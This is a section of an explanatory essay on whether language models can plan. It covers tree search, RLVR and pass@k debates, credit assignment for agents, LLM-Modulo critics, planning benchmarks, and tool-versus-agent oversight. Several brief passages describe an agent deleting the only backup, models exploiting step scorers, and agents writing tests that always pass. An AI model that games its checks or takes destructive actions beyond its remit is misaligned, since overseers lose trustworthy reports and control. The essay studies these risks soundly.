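This is useful evidence from a team that wanted tree search to work, but it describes early experiments without published scores. The researchers say their failure does not show that the approach can't work. They found that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists, but they could not use the search to keep improving the model over repeated rounds.

Others have since put search back into training. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds Monte Carlo tree search to RLVR because ordinary RLVR tends to plateau after thousands of steps, as the model's own attempts keep missing important lines of reasoning. Wei and colleagues describe a broader group of methods that use search to find good solutions and then train a model on them. A search program may therefore help to train a model even if the finished model doesn't need one.

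DeepSeek-R1 still benefits from procedures outside its own reasoning. It sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of argument, and taking its most common answer from many attempts raised its AIME score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent.

### The habits that training builds on

People usually publish solutions without the dead ends, so a model that learns from ordinary text rarely sees anyone fail and recover. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing failures helps. They used Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 except that the target number varies. For example, a player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by calculating 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

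The researchers trained one small model on 500,000 clean solutions like this one. They trained another on full records of search programs working on the same problems, including wrong turns and returns to earlier positions. Only 57 percent of those records ended in a solution, but the model trained on them solved 51 percent of new problems, compared with 26 percent for the model trained only on clean solutions.

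Rewarding correct answers then improved the search model's accuracy by another 5 or 6 percentage points. The model also solved about 4 percent of a set of problems that none of the search programs used to generate its training data could solve, so it was doing more than copying them. However, these results come from one arithmetic game, and Gandhi and colleagues expected search run outside the model to be more efficient for practical tasks in the short term.

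A year later, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They gave the same training on Countdown to two models with about 3 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60 percent, while Meta's Llama reached only 30 percent. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning:

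- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that has failed.
- **Subgoal setting:** splitting the problem into smaller ones.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the target, for example by asking which numbers divide it.

Qwen already used all four habits before reinforcement learning, especially the first two, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, the same reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones. Filler text of the same length did not help, so the benefit came from the habits rather than from more room to write.

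Reinforcement learning then changed the mix. In models that had seen all four habits, it strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. Late in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its failed tries and simply moved on to the next one. (Whether written reasoning shows a model's real plan is a separate question.)

These experiments weaken the claim that a model discovers planning from rewards alone. Rewards can only strengthen behavior that appears in some successful attempt, so they can't teach backtracking to a model that never backtracks. DeepSeek's base model had also seen a lot of reasoning before it was trained with rewards, including answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online. In DeepSeek's early experiments, base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve on the AIME. They wrote longer responses but tended to repeat themselves.

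### New ability or more reliable ability?

If training only strengthens what a model already does, it might make the model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, then

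$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model might solve one problem in 10 percent of its attempts and another in 2 percent. After training, it might solve the first in 90 percent of its attempts and never solve the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem would rise from 6 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

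In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than base models when given one or a few attempts, but base models overtook them when given many. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

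Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They also found that the base models were already likely to write the reasoning the trained models used. They conclude that current RLVR makes a model sample good reasoning more often but does not give it fundamentally new reasoning. Training a model on the output of a stronger one, by contrast, could expand the range of problems it solved.

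Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at high $k$ but dispute what it means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it within 256 attempts is already almost 100 percent. More training on that problem can barely raise that chance, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, which reduces its chance of solving other problems. So a model could learn to solve some new problems while its overall pass@k falls.

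The researchers found that this does happen. During ordinary training, a model with 7 billion parameters began to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times out of 256, while it lost a larger number that it could solve before. They then designed a method that concentrates training on problems the model has rarely or never solved. Here are the shares of problems solved on two math benchmarks, one of which is the 2025 AIME:

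| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary group-relative training | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Training focused on unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The focused method kept most of the single-attempt gain without the loss at 256 attempts. The gain at 256 attempts on the AIME amounts to only three problems, because the test has just 30. "Unsolvable" is also used loosely here, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore have been solvable before, but very rarely.

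That distinction may matter less for planning than it seems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that small gains in reliability multiply over a chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time solves a five-step problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.24$ percent. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70 percent, the probability becomes $0.7^5 \approx 17$ percent. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

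They tested this with four made-up systems of algebra, so the models could not have memorized the answers. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models' success rates on these longer problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some individual skills, because it maximizes the average reward.

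Researchers have also studied models' internals, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features (patterns of activity associated with reasoning) that had no measurable role early in training but a clear one by the end. However, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors mostly unchanged. Both can be true, since a model can gain a few new features without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

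The length of training also matters. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, a method that trains models for longer, kept expanding what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaued on others.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the case for training. RLVR clearly makes models more reliable, which can let them solve longer problems. It is still unclear whether RLVR also produces ways of reasoning that the base model lacked, and the experiments that track individual problems used small models. An agent on a live server needs reliability most because it usually gets one attempt, but a search program needs variety, and it has fewer options when a model's attempts have become more alike.

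### Training agents over many tool calls

Developers can train an agent in the same way by treating a whole job, with all its tool calls, as one attempt. A verifier then checks the outcome. For the website move, it could check whether every page loads from the new host and whether the database has the same records as before. The training program runs the job several times on test servers, compares the results and updates the model. It trains the model only on the text the model wrote, since the tool results came from elsewhere.

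Those results give the model information it could not have produced itself, such as how a server responds to a bad command. Yue and colleagues are skeptical of current RLVR, but they name this kind of interaction as a way for training to go beyond the base model. In the simulated household from the previous section, a model trained to think before acting did about as well as one that used tree search.

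Real jobs take longer than math problems and are harder to learn from. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each result took so long to check. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 49.2 percent of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 42.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base without the long reasoning training. The gap was much larger on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, where they scored 79.8 and 39.2 percent.

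Agents also rarely succeed at long jobs. If an agent completes a job 1 percent of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 92 percent of the time, leaving no successes for the formula to compare with the failures.

Even when an attempt succeeds, the reward doesn't identify which actions caused the success. If an agent takes 200 actions to move the website and earns a single reward at the end, the group-relative formula gives all 200 the same advantage, perhaps +1.73. These include the test that caught a broken database connection, forty pointless directory listings, and the deletion of a backup that luckily nobody needed. If the agent does 199 things right and then makes one fatal mistake, all 200 actions become less likely. Working out how much each action contributed to the outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

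With enough attempts, much of this averages out. An action that appears in every attempt gets no net push, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. An action that helps appears more often in the successes. But the more actions there are, the more of them will appear in the successes by chance, so the agent needs more attempts to tell which ones help. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long tasks by Chen and colleagues, finds that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by adding rewards for individual steps.

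One way to do this is to estimate the chance of success before and after each action and give the action credit for the difference:

$$\text{credit}_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V$ is the value estimate and $s_t$ is the state before action $t$. In a shortened version of the website move, the estimates might look like this:

| Action | Chance of success before | After | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the site | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
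| Test the copy and repair its database connection | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| Delete the only backup to free up space | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| Change the DNS records | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Watch the traffic and confirm that everything works | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.40 |

The credits add up to 0.50, which is the final result minus the initial estimate. The deletion still counts against the agent even though the job succeeded. Training with a single final reward would have encouraged the deletion.

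These estimates are hard to get. Developers can pay people to judge individual steps, which is expensive. They can train a second model to predict success, but it is often as large as the first, and DeepSeek chose the group-relative formula partly to avoid training one. They can also restart the job several times from the same intermediate state and count the successes. Wei and colleagues report that researchers increasingly use tree search to label reasoning steps without human help. Restarting an agent's job this way requires a test server that the developers can reset.

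DeepSeek also tried a model that scores reasoning steps and decided that it was not worth using in large-scale training. Steps were hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer. Defining a step is easier for agents because each tool call is a natural step, but the other two problems remain. An agent that earns a reward for every passed test could learn to write tests that always pass. Chen and colleagues add that the step-level measures used to evaluate agents may rest on the same assumptions about progress as the rewards used to train them. In that case, an agent that only appears to make progress could do well on both.

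### Can a trained model change its plan?

Critics object that training stores plans in the weights, which don't change during a task. The website agent may have learned a routine that suits most hosts but not the current one. According to Wei and colleagues, reinforcement learning makes lasting changes to a model that carry over to related tasks, whereas a search program uses rewards to work out what to do in the current case, without changing the weights.

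Supporters reply that training stores a way of making plans, and that the plan itself is in the text the model writes. A chess player's knowledge doesn't change much during a game either, but the player can still abandon an attack. When the agent writes "the copy can't reach its database, so I should fix that before changing the DNS records," the sentence becomes part of its input and affects what it does next. Tool results also become part of the input, so if visitors start seeing errors after the switch, the agent can read the error log, drop its plan and point the domain back at the old host.

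The reply refutes the claim that a trained model can't revise its plans, since models like DeepSeek-R1 do so in the middle of a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that they revise them when they should. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A tool can supply that information, but only if the agent requests it. An agent trained on sites without email may never check whether the old host also handles the company's mail, and no error message will reveal the problem before someone notices that messages have stopped arriving.

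## The case that models need outside checkers, and what planning tests show

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has argued for years that nobody should run a language model's plan until something other than the model has checked it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make the best-known version of this argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They claim that a language model can't produce reliable plans or recognize its own bad ones, so it should suggest candidates for a separate program to accept or reject.

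The evidence for this was strong when they wrote. Since then, the best models have caught up with specialized planners on a hard set of competition problems. But GPT-5, which did well on those problems, solved fewer than a third of a set of sliding-tile puzzles.

### Knowing the steps and fitting them together

Kambhampati and colleagues split planning into two parts. The first is knowing which actions exist in the domain, what each one requires and what people usually do. The second is assembling those actions into a sequence in which no step interferes with another.

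Language models know a lot about most domains because people have written so much about them. According to the paper, a model produces a plan by approximate retrieval, which means it generates something that resembles the plans in its training text. The result may look right to a casual reader, especially if nobody intends to follow it exactly, as with a wedding plan. But nothing in this process ensures that the steps work together. A model asked to move a website will mention copying the database and changing the DNS records, because every guide does, but it could still put those steps in an order that loses any purchases customers make between them.

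One of their reasons is that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is, which they think rules out principled reasoning. This argument applies less to models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write more tokens for harder problems.

Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that a model can fix a bad plan by reviewing it. Checking a plan is usually easier than finding one, so people hoped that models would catch their own mistakes. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this helps only a system that actually runs the check, and not a model that retrieves plausible criticism in the same way it retrieves plausible plans.

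They cite experiments in which GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a color. The model was no better at verifying colorings than at finding them, and criticizing its own answers made its results worse, because it passed over correct colorings and ended on a wrong one. They make a similar complaint about Tree of Thoughts. In the Game of 24, where a few lines of arithmetic can check an answer, they found that the model's own criticisms were often wrong.

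### The LLM-Modulo loop

Their alternative, LLM-Modulo, puts the model in a loop with programs called critics. Blocksworld, a simple puzzle in which a robot hand moves one block at a time, shows how it works.

A critic needs an exact description of every action. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, give the usual one. A state $s$ is a set of facts. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, facts it makes true $\text{add}(a)$, and facts it makes false $\text{del}(a)$. The action is possible only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it then leads to the state

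$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it.

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B.

1. The model proposes: pick up A, stack A on B.
2. The critic tries the first action and finds a broken precondition. It returns "step 1 fails: A is not clear, because C is on it."
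3. The loop adds this message to the prompt, and the model proposes: unstack C from A, pick up A, stack A on B.
4. The critic gets one step further and returns "step 2 fails: the hand is not empty, because it holds C."
5. The model proposes: unstack C from A, put C on the table, pick up A, stack A on B.
6. Every precondition now holds and the final state includes "A on B," so the loop releases the plan.

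A critic can return anything from "try again" to a list of every error or a suggested repair. Several critics can work on one plan. In a travel planner, one might check the budget and another the timetable. A language model can judge style and preferences, but Kambhampati and colleagues don't trust one to judge correctness.

A planner is sound if it never returns an invalid plan, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. LLM-Modulo is sound if its critics are. It is complete only if the model eventually proposes a valid plan, and in practice the model often doesn't. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the loop solved 82 percent of Blocksworld problems and 70 percent of problems in a package-delivery domain. GPT-4 solved about 34 percent of Blocksworld problems in a single try. If every problem had that same chance of being solved on each try, 15 independent tries would solve more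 than 99 percent of them. So there were probably some problems that the model was unlikely to solve however many times it tried.

People do have a role in this design. An expert checks the description of the actions once for each domain, and the user fills in missing goals once for each problem. The paper deliberately keeps people out of the inner loop. It would take too much of their time, and someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be doing the planning. (The paper compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.)

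### PlanBench, Mystery Blocksworld and o1

Much of the evidence came from *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from the same group. Its standard test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. To find out whether models were reasoning about the rules or relying on familiar words, the researchers also wrote a "Mystery" version, which has the same rules under misleading names:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
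|---|---|
| Pick up a block | Attack an object |
| Put down a block | Succumb an object |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome an object from another |
| Unstack a block from another | Feast an object from another |
| The block is clear | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand holds the block | Pain |

A classical planner solves both versions equally well because it ignores what the names mean, but language models did much worse on the Mystery version. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 percent of the standard problems, while no ordinary model reached 5 percent on the Mystery version. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange names back, GPT-4 reached only 10 percent, which is hard to explain if it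 was working from the rules.

The same paper tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a week earlier as its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% |
| Same problems, Mystery names | 52.8% |
| Same problems, random strings as names | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks, at least 20 steps | 23.6% |

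A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found a similar gap in a second domain, where o1-preview solved 94 percent of the problems with normal names and 52 percent with disguised ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues called this a huge improvement and described o1 as an approximate reasoner, unlike earlier models, which they described as approximate retrievers. But they also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognized 27 percent of them as impossible and wrote a full plan, which had to be wrong, for 54 percent. With random names, it also declared 11.5 percent of the solvable problems impossible. An agent on a real job needs to be able to tell whether a goal is achievable. The website agent, for example, should notice before it begins that Friday is too soon for the recommended DNS changeover.

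### Frontier models against competition planners

Corrêa and colleagues overturned the claim that language models can't plan, at least for the best models of early 2026. They made 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, while PlanBench's standard ones have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

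Each model received the formal description of the domain and the problem, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. A problem counted as solved only if the verifier accepted the plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. One of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's track for finding any valid plan, however long.

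| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with several robots | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
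| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

The GPT models improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large gain probably comes from its training on problems that require reasoning.

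Gemini's overall lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times. Gemini solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in those two domains but 25 fewer in the other six combined, and only about half as many in Rovers. Two other planners tested in the paper, LAMA and DecStar, solved 204 and 227 problems. Running all three planners on every problem would have solved at least 253. An 11-problem lead is also small for a test with one attempt per problem, since chance can affect the totals. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport problems with scrambled names than with normal ones, probably by chance. The word "rival" in the paper's title therefore describes the result better than "surpass" would.

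The results on the scrambled problems are more impressive. The researchers replaced every name with a random string, the kind of change that had made earlier models fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems after the change. The number solved fell from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, and from 20 to zero for GPT-4.1.

Gemini may have recognized some of these puzzles anyway. In its written reasoning, it often identified the domain for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, for example by noticing that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. It never did this for the other four domains, and there it solved only seven fewer problems after the scrambling, so remembering a famous puzzle can't explain most of its success.

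Some models still solve far fewer planning problems when the names in them change. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld problems without changing the problems' structure. The share of problems that a language model solved fell from 67.5 to 40 percent. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions.

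### Tests that models still failed

The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order, which never takes more than 31 moves with perfect play. In November 2025, Schepanowski and Ling's *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* tested four models on 50 of these puzzles, without code or other tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 8 percent with a plain prompt and 30 percent when the prompt showed it how to search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with a plain prompt and none with the other prompts.

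GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68 percent when the researchers told it what had gone wrong, let it continue from the last valid position and revealed the length of the shortest solution. Its solutions took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

In another version, a program listed the legal moves and the model only had to pick one. The program then updated the board and called the model again. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which counted as a failure.

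Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning, but the setup also made planning difficult. The prompt gave the model the board, the legal moves and its own previous move, but not the earlier positions it had to avoid or any plan it had made. A person who had to choose each move from a new photograph of the board, with no memory of the game, would probably repeat earlier positions too.

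Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, found similar loops when models did have a record of where they had been. Their test uses a game in which the player travels from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. At each of up to 30 steps, the model sees the current page's title, up to 50 links, the target and the list of pages visited so far. Here are the success rates for some of the strongest models, by the length of the shortest route:

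| Model | 3 or 4 links | 5 or 6 links | 7 or 8 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% |

The models usually began sensibly by heading for a broad page with many links, such as "France," and they wrote out possible routes from there. They had trouble changing course when a route failed. In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, an Indian village. It found the right district by step 8, then spent most of the remaining steps going back and forth between two neighboring pages, Bawal and Rewari. It revisited a page in 86 percent of the hardest games, and it won only about a tenth of those but all of the others.

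In the games that the researchers read closely, the models nearly always noticed that they were repeating themselves, so poor memory probably doesn't explain all of the looping. However, the prompt listed only the pages visited, not the reasoning behind each choice. Human performance isn't an obvious standard for the models here, because on a set of easier games played by the public, three leading models won every time and took fewer unnecessary steps than the human players, who won 98.5 percent.

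### Two kinds of planning ability

*ACPBench Hard* breaks planning into eight smaller tasks. They include predicting what an action changes, listing every action that is currently possible, finding the first impossible step in a plan, and identifying landmarks, which are facts that every working plan must make true. In the truck example, "package on truck" is a landmark because the package can't reach London otherwise.

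Kokel and colleagues found that o1-preview correctly answered 89 percent of the questions about an action's effects and 80 percent of those about the next step toward the goal, but at most 66 percent on each of the other six tasks. The scoring is strict. When the truck and the package are both in Paris, for example, the possible actions are to load the package and to drive. A model that names only one of them gets no credit, even if it can identify the right next step.

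In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether the uneven scores reflect one planning ability or several. They gave the benchmark to open models with up to 27 billion parameters and analyzed the answers with item response theory, a method that educational testers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions. Two abilities explained the pattern best, combined like this:

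$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$ are the model's two abilities, and $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$ are how much of each ability the question demands. The function $\sigma$ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.95 and 0.10, the chance of a correct answer is 9.5 percent, and raising 0.95 to 0.99 adds less than half a point. (A model with four abilities predicted held-out answers slightly better, but the researchers judged the gain too small to justify the added complexity.)

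Huang and colleagues found that larger models and longer written reasoning improved what they call operational reasoning, which means working out whether an action is possible and what it changes. Neither improved structural enumeration much, which means working out everything that could or could not happen from a given state. The researchers also had models keep files of the states they had visited, the dead ends they had found and the options still open, as a search program would. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning.

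### Why these results are compatible

Some of the disagreement comes from the age of the models tested. The *ACPBench Hard* scores above come from a 2024 model, and the 8-puzzle scores come from 2025 models. Corrêa and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1, from early 2026, as did Ziomek and colleagues. Huang and colleagues used recent models that were much smaller than the leading systems, and they say larger models might behave differently.

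Scores on interactive tests can go out of date especially quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a model must work out by acting in them. The models often recognized what a single action did but drew the wrong general rule from it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the later GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent.

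Dates can't fully explain the results, because Gemini 3.1 beat a competition-winning planner and still lost 71 percent of the hardest Wikipedia games. In the competition problems, the model has the complete rules, knows the whole initial state and can reason up to its token limit before giving one answer. In the Wikipedia game, it can't see how all the pages are linked, so it has to guess where a page leads, follow a link and revise its guess.

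Long plans also aren't always hard to find. GPT-5 wrote a valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. That method works for any number of blocks and never requires choosing a move without knowing whether it leads to the goal, so the main difficulty is keeping track of the blocks. The 8-puzzle has no similarly easy method, because moving one tile into place tends to push another out. In Sokoban, one of Gemini's weak domains, some mistakes can't be undone, because the player can't pull a box back out of a corner.

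The finding about two abilities is consistent with this. To find one valid plan, a model has to predict the effects of its actions and have a good method or hunch about where to go, but it doesn't have to know everything that could happen. It needs that knowledge to prove that no plan exists or that no shorter plan exists, and the smaller models were worst at questions of this kind. Nobody has shown that the largest models have the same weakness, but it would explain how a model can write good plans and still be poor at telling when a goal can't be reached.

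### What remains of the skeptical case

The best language models now do more than retrieve plans. A model that solves 231 problems full of random strings is working largely from the rules.

Language models still can't guarantee that their plans are valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems with normal names. A sound classical planner returns nothing when it fails, so its user knows, but a language model may return a confidently worded plan that breaks at step 140. Corrêa and colleagues counted only plans that passed their verifier, so the 245 successes came from the model and an outside checker together. Without the checker, a user would have had no sure way to tell these plans from the invalid ones.

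Models have become better at checking plans, although the evidence is incomplete. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters found the first impossible step in 93.1 percent of faulty plans. Every plan in that test was faulty, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would approve a bad plan or reject a good one. For a formal problem, there is little reason to accept even a small error rate, because a program can check the plan exactly with very little computation.

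Classical planners also keep a clear advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible. Corrêa and colleagues required only valid plans, and they know of no method that relies purely on a language model's output and guarantees the shortest one. That guarantee matters to a delivery company that pays for every mile, but less to a team moving its website, which would accept a plan with two unnecessary steps.

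The gap between language models and classical planners is widest in the time, money and hardware they need. In 2024, o1-preview took about 40 seconds per ordinary Blocksworld problem and cost $42 per hundred problems. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all of them on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. In the newer tests, DeepSeek-R1 needed over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the competition planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished within seconds.

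These comparisons all start from a problem that someone has written in a formal language, which takes a lot of expert work. A language model can start from a request in ordinary language, such as "move our website by Friday."

### When the model can write the solver

Most agents can write and run code, so they don't have to choose between planning in their own text and using a planner. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions, and a short program can search them all in seconds. A model that writes this program correctly gets the shortest solution every time. Schepanowski and Ling banned code because they wanted to measure the model's own planning, which a search program would have hidden. But someone deciding whether to give an agent a job needs to know what it can do with its tools.

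Researchers have combined language models with classical planners for several years. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) traces the approach to LLM+P, a 2023 system in which the model turns a request into a formal problem file, a classical planner solves it, and a last step puts the plan back into ordinary language. Later systems add helpers that repair faulty files, for example by fixing the syntax, and a large model chooses which helper to call at every step. *Training the Orchestrator* uses a small local model instead, which makes the choice with a single token and so costs much less.

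Kambhampati and colleagues think translation is too small a role for a language model. A planner accepts only problems that fit its formal language, and many real problems don't. A set of critics is more flexible, since each critic has to examine only one aspect of the plan.

With either design, errors are now most likely to occur in the description of the problem. Huang and colleagues tested this by having the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model write a program that listed all the states a problem could reach. The program's list was correct for 325 of 1,040 questions, and the final answer was correct for all 325. But the model often described the problem wrongly, and the program then searched the wrong set of states. On questions about which facts can never become true, the model scored 35.4 percent with its own programs and 56.9 percent by reasoning in words. When the researchers supplied a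 correct and complete list, it scored 70 percent.

A solver's guarantee covers only the problem as described. Suppose the website agent describes the site as its files and its database. A planner can then prove that the move will work, even if it would stop a scheduled job on the old host that sends out the company's invoices. LLM-Modulo has an expert check the description once for each domain, which suits a warehouse where the same trucks run every day. Every company's servers are different, so almost every job is a new domain for the website agent and would need its own check.

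It also matters whether the model can skip the check. In LLM-Modulo, the loop runs outside the model and releases a plan only after the critics approve it. An agent that merely has access to a code tool can run a command without checking it first. A harness can prevent this for the most important actions, for example by blocking deletion of the old database until a separate program has compared its records with those on the new host.

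## Views on how far a planning system should act alone

A harness can limit what an agent does alone, for example by blocking a deletion until a program has compared two databases. People may disagree about where to set such limits even when they trust the agent's plan. Two people might both trust a plan for moving a website but disagree about whether the agent should carry it out while they sleep. Some people would have the agent only give advice. Others would vary its freedom with the task, or let it work alone and then inspect the result. Still others think developers should not build certain planning systems at all.

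### Planners that only advise

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about advanced AI pursuing its own goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one of his objections, that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves the driver to decide whether to take them.

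*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it in a form people can follow, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would score well. Suppose someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, and the calculation finds that killing everyone or curing every disease would work. An agent carries out whichever plan scores higher, while a tool lists both and leaves the choice to people.

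This arrangement is attractive because a planner can misunderstand what people want without doing harm, as long as somebody notices the mistake before acting on its advice. Karnofsky also thought it would have few drawbacks, because most software already worked this way. IBM's Watson answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by itself, but it could just as well display its top candidate answers with a score for each.

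For the website move, a tool would print the commands, warn that email might stop working, and offer a slower alternative. A person would type every command. Alexey Grigorev adopted roughly this arrangement after losing his course platform. But it protects the team only as far as they understand the plan, and one harmful command in a list of 200 is much harder to spot than a plan to kill everyone.

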